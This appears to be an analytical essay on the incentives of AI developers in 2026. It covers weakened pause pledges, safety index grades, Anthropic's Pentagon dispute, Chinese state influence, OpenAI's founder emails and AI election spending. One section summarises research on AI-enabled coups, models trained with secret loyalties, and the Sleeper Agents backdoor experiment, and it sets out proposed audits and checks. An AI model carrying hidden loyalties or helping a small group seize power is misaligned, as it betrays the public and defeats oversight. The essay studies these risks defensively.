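| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safety measures fall behind the models' capabilities | February 2026: delay development if Anthropic is leading the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI | 2023: release no model whose risk is above "medium" after safeguards, and stop developing any model whose risk stays "critical" | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
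| Google DeepMind | 2024: put development or release on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards aren't ready | February 2025: its use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta | 2025: stop developing a model if it poses a "critical" risk that Meta can't reduce | Weakened or abandoned by mid-2026, according to the institute |

Most of the reasons concerned rivals. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. Google DeepMind argued that one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. OpenAI said it would lower its requirements only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would tell the public and keep its safeguards stricter than its rival's. The institute's reviewers called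 these changes a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to protect the company's mission, while Google and Meta don't. Companies in both groups weakened their promises, so having such a body does not seem to have protected those promises.

Profit did not necessarily outweigh the mission at all four companies. In the race model, even a humanitarian developer will cut corners if it expects a rival's success to be a disaster, and it would regret having promised to stop alone. Amodei still holds something like this view. He rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Rejecting a pause also serves Anthropic's shareholders, so we can't tell from that decision which reason mattered more.

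Nine months after Anthropic weakened its promise, it delayed its next model even though its policy didn't require a delay. But a developer that decides for itself when to pause can choose times when pausing does it little harm, and rivals can't rely on it to pause again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about earlier slowdowns. He called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

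By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they might support a coordinated slowdown. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depended on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together under terms each could verify. None of the companies said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying of Anthropic's proposal, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down".

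The conditions are reasonable, since a pause that only careful developers observe could leave the least careful one in the lead. But they also mean that the offer commits the company to very little, because it can support a pause without expecting one to happen. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence than its earlier offer because the company acted without waiting for anyone else.

### The AI Safety Index

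The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. For its summer 2026 grades, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The existential safety area covers plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a similar catastrophe.

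Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded each company in each area. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Owner | Grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company with a mission guardian | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
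| OpenAI | Company with a mission guardian | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Listed company | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | Listed company | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | Listed company | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Listed company | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | Listed company (SpaceX) | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | Private company | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Private company | F | 0.33 | F |

The table shows who owned each company at the end of 2026. The two companies with mission guardians averaged 2.47, the other listed companies 1.15 and the other private companies 0.40. The kind of owner accounts for about 78% of the variation in these scores, whereas random groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the kind of owner accounted for only 4% of the variation.

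Stated aims fit the scores even better. The three developers that say they want AI to benefit humanity (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) took the first three places, and this division accounts for about 85% of the variation. But the same three also have the strongest models, so dividing developers by capability would give the same figure. Companies with the strongest models have more dangers to test for, get more attention from governments and can afford larger safety teams, so these three might have scored just as well without saying they want to benefit humanity.

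Some of the indicators also favour mission-led companies by design. One covers structure and mandate, so a company can earn credit for having a mission guardian even if the guardian never acts. This can't explain the whole pattern, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also got the three highest grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety and information sharing.

Answering the institute's survey probably helped companies' scores as well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not complete it. These companies took the last four places. They may have worse practices, or the reviewers may have known less about them. Alibaba scored only 0.01 below Z.ai, which did reply.

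The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has a strong position of its own on AI risk. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) links to that letter as an example of the calls to slow AI that developers have heard for years. In October 2025 the institute also organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey.

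A company that sincerely disagrees with the Future of Life Institute about superintelligence will therefore lose some marks for that opinion. The independent reviewers limit this bias but may share some of it. In comments the institute published, Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", and Russell said companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". A reviewer who thought the danger was much smaller might grade the same companies higher or rank them differently.

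Most of the indicators concern tests, plans and disclosure, so the grades are weak evidence of whether a company would give up money to delay a release. The recommendations are more useful. The institute advised OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its internal safety advisory group. It also found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Even a good evaluation may not delay a model if the people who want to launch it also make the final decision.

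### Commercial reasons for caution

Amodei's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", makes Anthropic's motives especially hard to infer because he wants caution to be a commercial advantage. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He describes a similar effect with customers and the media. If he is right, a company that cared only about profit should copy many of Anthropic's precautions, so the better the strategy works, the less mission-led developers will differ from ordinary ones.

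Reputation mattered especially to Anthropic in November 2026. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months. A coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. A developer that recruits people who worry about AI needs to keep their trust, so a delay could help it hire and retain staff. In its summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it hopes to use "reputational pressure" to counter incentives to put profit above safety.

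Liability is another commercial reason to be careful. In his essay, Amodei argued that new laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. This is some evidence of a mission, since most companies would welcome less liability. But the position could also be commercial, because a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may expect them to pay most of the damages.

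Business customers have their own reasons to want caution. A bank that lets an AI agent work in its systems needs to know that the agent will follow instructions, and it won't want a model that might attack other companies. This helps explain why developers work on alignment and test models before release. It doesn't easily explain why a company would wait 14 days before letting its own researchers use a model, since customers would hardly notice the wait unless the company announced it.

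A shortage of computing power could explain some of the most visible restrictions. A company that can't serve every customer may be better off offering its largest model to only a few organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Delaying a pretraining run also frees computers for paying customers or other research. Outsiders would need to know how much spare computing power Anthropic had at the time, and how the company used it, to judge this explanation.

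Amodei says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to follow its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is only partly convinced. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. The cases from 2026 fit this description fairly well. Commercial motives could explain the restriction of Mythos Preview and probably the delay in pretraining, and the government imposed the limits on Fable 5.

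Anthropic's 14-day wait and its transfer of more than 100 people away from building models are harder to explain commercially, but both had barely begun by early December. They would be much stronger evidence that its mission guides its decisions if Anthropic continued them while a less cautious rival was overtaking it.

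## How political power enters, through states and through founders

The US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 without owning any shares in Anthropic. Governments can also build AI themselves, and the people who run AI companies may want political power. These three routes to political influence over AI lead to different expectations about who knows what a system can do, who can stop its owner, and what the owner uses it for.

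| Route | Secrecy | Oversight | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state builds or owns the system | High for military work, low for public infrastructure | Legislators, auditors and courts, if they have access | Defence, public services, national influence |
| A state directs private developers | Depends on what officials want to hide or spread | Officials check the company, and courts may check the officials | Whatever officials ask for and the company can't refuse |
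| A developer or its founders seek power | High, especially about intentions | Staff, directors and regulators, if they find out | Political influence or, at the extreme, control of a government |

### When a state builds the system

Public ownership does not guarantee public oversight. The US government built the atomic bomb in such secrecy that Harry Truman, the vice president, learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. The following year Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission and created its own committee to supervise it. The government owned the programme throughout, but elected representatives had far more access after the war. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, similar to the one that built the bomb. The secrecy rules of such a programme would mostly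 determine whether it answered to voters or to a handful of officials.

The publicly owned AI projects that outsiders know about, such as the Swiss Apertus and the Emirati Falcon, have been quite open. This sample is biased because it leaves out any secret military projects. The 2020 survey of AGI projects, which found military links at nine of them, had the same limitation. Neither Apertus nor Falcon is among the world's strongest models, so their openness is little evidence of what a state would do with a model that strong.

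### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A dispute in 2026 tested whether a developer would keep to its declared mission under pressure from a powerful customer. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

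Those two limits existed only on paper. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The order and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* give most of the sequence:

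| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The department asks Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gives up most of its restrictions but keeps the two limits |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into all AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refuses |
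| 27 February | President Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice that it is a "supply chain risk" |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in two courts |
| 27 August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington, DC, rules for the department under a different law |
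| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. He objected to fully autonomous weapons on technical grounds. He thought they might one day be critical for national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He objected to mass surveillance for a political reason. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

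DW quoted the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about who would decide. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defended the government's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that a military can't plan properly around a critical AI system if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it.

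That is a good reason to buy from another company, but it doesn't explain the punishment. Hegseth had threatened either to label Anthropic a security risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other. Scientific American reported that, before the break, a senior official had told Axios the administration would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

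### Two courts and a rival's contract

The California judge, Rita Lin, concluded that the government had wanted to make an example of a critic. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, denied the company a fair process and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. One piece of evidence was that officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after declaring it a danger, and told the company "we are very close here". Lin also held that the department was free to choose another supplier.

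On the appeals court, two of three judges upheld a separate label that the department had issued under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in the California case, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic, and the two courts differed over how far judges should defer to it.

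The case was still open in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In its petition, Anthropic warns that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon has meanwhile carried out its threat. In March it ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and it has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

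OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* reproduces a clause that permits "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected. But OpenAI said that it would run the model only on cloud servers, with its own safety software, and that the contract ruled out using the model for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The Decoder thought "all lawful purposes" left plenty of room for interpretation. If Amodei is right that some mass surveillance is currently legal, whether the department could use OpenAI's model for it depends on which part of the contract prevails.

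OpenAI took the business, but its response was not simply opportunistic. *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk and asked for the same terms to be available to every developer. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Hegseth had told Anthropic, correctly, that he had many other vendors to choose from.

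### Did the mission survive?

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of a guiding aim than its delayed releases. A company interested only in profit could have signed the department's terms and lost little, since it could neither monitor nor enforce the limits it was giving up. By refusing, Anthropic risked far more than the $200 million agreement. It told the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

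Refusing also helped Anthropic commercially. Users moved Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, and many of Anthropic's staff had joined because of its mission and might have left if it had given way. But Amodei could not have counted on the rise in downloads when he refused, and Hegseth had already threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company that worked with the military.

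The part of its mission that Anthropic kept was also fairly narrow. The company had given up most of its restrictions before the argument became public, and serving the military was never in dispute. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company had much more in common with the department than it had differences, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. The two limits Anthropic held to covered only its own models, so another company's model could still be used for the same purposes.

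### How China supports and limits its developers

Most leading Chinese developers are private, and officials influence them mainly through investment, regulatory approval and access to leaders. State funds have bought small stakes in DeepSeek. In 2023 a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Investors call such a stake a "golden share" because it usually brings influence out of proportion to its size. Since August 2023 companies have had to register chatbots and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public, and the rules require content to reflect "core socialist values". President Xi Jinping invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

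In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

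The exemption protects technology that Chinese developers have already made public, which no government could recall anyway. It offers less protection for new models, which aren't public until their developers release them. The draft includes simplified licensing for open-source exports, so officials seem to expect developers to seek approval before publishing restricted technology. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers must also register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The system will mainly give officials information about new models if they approve nearly every request, but refusing requests would let them block the release of China's most capable open models without owning any of the companies.

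American politicians worry instead that China releases too much. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs called the adoption of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American alternatives.

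The chairmen's examples are evidence of American demand, but they don't show that Beijing directed the supply. DeepSeek and Alibaba have their own commercial reasons to release weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers doesn't have to send data to China, though the model might still contain hidden flaws or political bias. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a rival government, but anyone with the weights can repeat such a test.

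State influence on the content of Chinese models is therefore well supported, but state influence on their release is not. No order for DeepSeek or Alibaba to publish or withhold a particular model has become public. Outsiders also don't know what state investors asked for in return for their money, or whether officials gave either company informal advice, which might leave no written record. DeepSeek published new conditions for releasing weights soon after the draft controls, but this doesn't establish whether the state influences its releases.

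The final export rules should make this easier to judge. If DeepSeek and Alibaba both start withholding models at the same level of capability soon after the rules take effect, official pressure will be the most likely explanation. If one keeps publishing models as strong as those the other withholds, company strategy probably matters more.

### What OpenAI's founders feared about each other

A developer's leaders may also want power for themselves. The best direct evidence of how leaders have discussed this is the early correspondence between OpenAI's founders, which Elon Musk's lawyers filed in 2024 in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

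In June 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman suggested to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what to do when it wasn't obvious what that required: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed. The plan was charitable, but it would have given five rich, unelected men control over some of the world's most important decisions.

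Two years later the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and Musk initially wanted to control it. On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman, on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want this, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much control mattered to Musk. He reminded Musk that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. In the same email, he asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and how AGI connected to his political goals.

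Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless its founders committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He had earlier written that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew.

These emails show that the founders took the danger seriously when OpenAI was still a small charity, and that each of them could justify wanting control by pointing to someone worse who might get it. Enmity towards a rival, which encouraged corner-cutting in the race models, gave the founders a reason to concentrate power. The emails don't show that Musk or Altman planned to rule anyone. Sutskever was inferring Musk's intentions from how he bargained, and people who start companies often insist on control for ordinary reasons.

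### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, set out how this could go wrong on a much larger scale. Anyone who seizes a country today needs the help of many other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove this obstacle. The three researchers, who work on the long-term effects of AI, describe three ways for a small group to take advantage:

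- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or company openly replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. The model could pass this loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, including military ones.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the use of far more capable AI than anyone else, and so have the equivalent of a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers.

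Nobody has seized a country in this way, so the argument rests on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. But one step, hiding a behaviour in a model, has experimental support. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Hiding a model's loyalty to a person through years of varied use would be much harder than making it react to a date, and nobody knows whether it can be done.

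Exclusive access looks less likely while several developers have models of similar strength, and more likely if one developer pulls far ahead or a government merges them all into a single project. So a national project could end the race between American companies but also create the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues fear.

AI could also weaken an informal check on company leaders, which is their staff's ability to threaten to quit. In 2023 OpenAI's staff used this threat to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman, and it worked because the company could not run without them. Staff could also use it against a chief executive who tried to misuse a model, but it would be less effective as AI does more of their work. *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, lists AI companies themselves among the actors that might use AI to seize power.

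Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against using AI to help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems so that those parties can check one another. These recommendations have the advantage that they don't depend on knowing anyone's motives, and a well-meaning leader loses little by accepting them.

### Who should check whom

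An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army uses AI, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's trustees or founders. Public ownership could add to this accountability, because legislators could demand test results and no shareholders would lose money from a delay. Private developers may also need a state to restrain them, since no independent evaluator can make a developer stop. OpenAI's foundation, for example, kept its power to appoint the company's directors after two state attorneys general intervened.

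But governments can also misuse AI. Anthropic's two limits cover mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, the uses that would most help a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally. People who trust existing law and the courts to prevent this will tend to side with the department. Those who think the law is out of date, or that officials would ignore it, will see some value in a supplier that can refuse.

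Anthropic's critics can fairly say that it should persuade Congress to change the law instead of writing its own rules into contracts. Still, Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. That is close to Lin's position, and it suggests a workable division of power in which the state and its suppliers are free to choose whom they deal with, and neither punishes the other. This arrangement protects the public only if there are enough independent suppliers and some of them will refuse.

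### Developers' money in elections

If states are to check developers, it matters who pays to elect the lawmakers. In the 2026 midterm elections, most of the AI industry's election spending went through two networks of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't donate to candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
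| Aim | Light regulation, and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Notable donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Most of these figures come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026.

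That headline was wrong about Anthropic's gift. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* later revealed that the company had barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. In July Anthropic (2026) gave the nonprofit, Public First Action, a second $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence any election. The restriction may matter less than it appears to, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic was far from the nonprofit's only source of money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Amodei's personal $1 million went directly to the super PAC, which can spend it on campaigns, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation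 super PAC* (2026).

The networks' largest fight was over Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million of spending across all the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was spent on Bores, slightly less than Stan's figure for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have affected who won the seat more than how the winner will vote on AI.

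After that, the networks largely avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. AI super PACs spent about $79 million across 68 seats. That is less than half of the $170 million that the cryptocurrency industry spent, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

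Some of the money was hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have a mission guardian and say they want to benefit humanity, yet OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides on AI regulation. A humanitarian aim therefore doesn't predict which laws a developer's leaders will support. The profit motive doesn't predict this either, because light rules save every developer money, while strict rules may hurt smaller competitors more than an established company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation for that reason. The donations are good evidence of which laws Brockman and Amodei want, but the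 election filings can't show whether either man wants power for himself.
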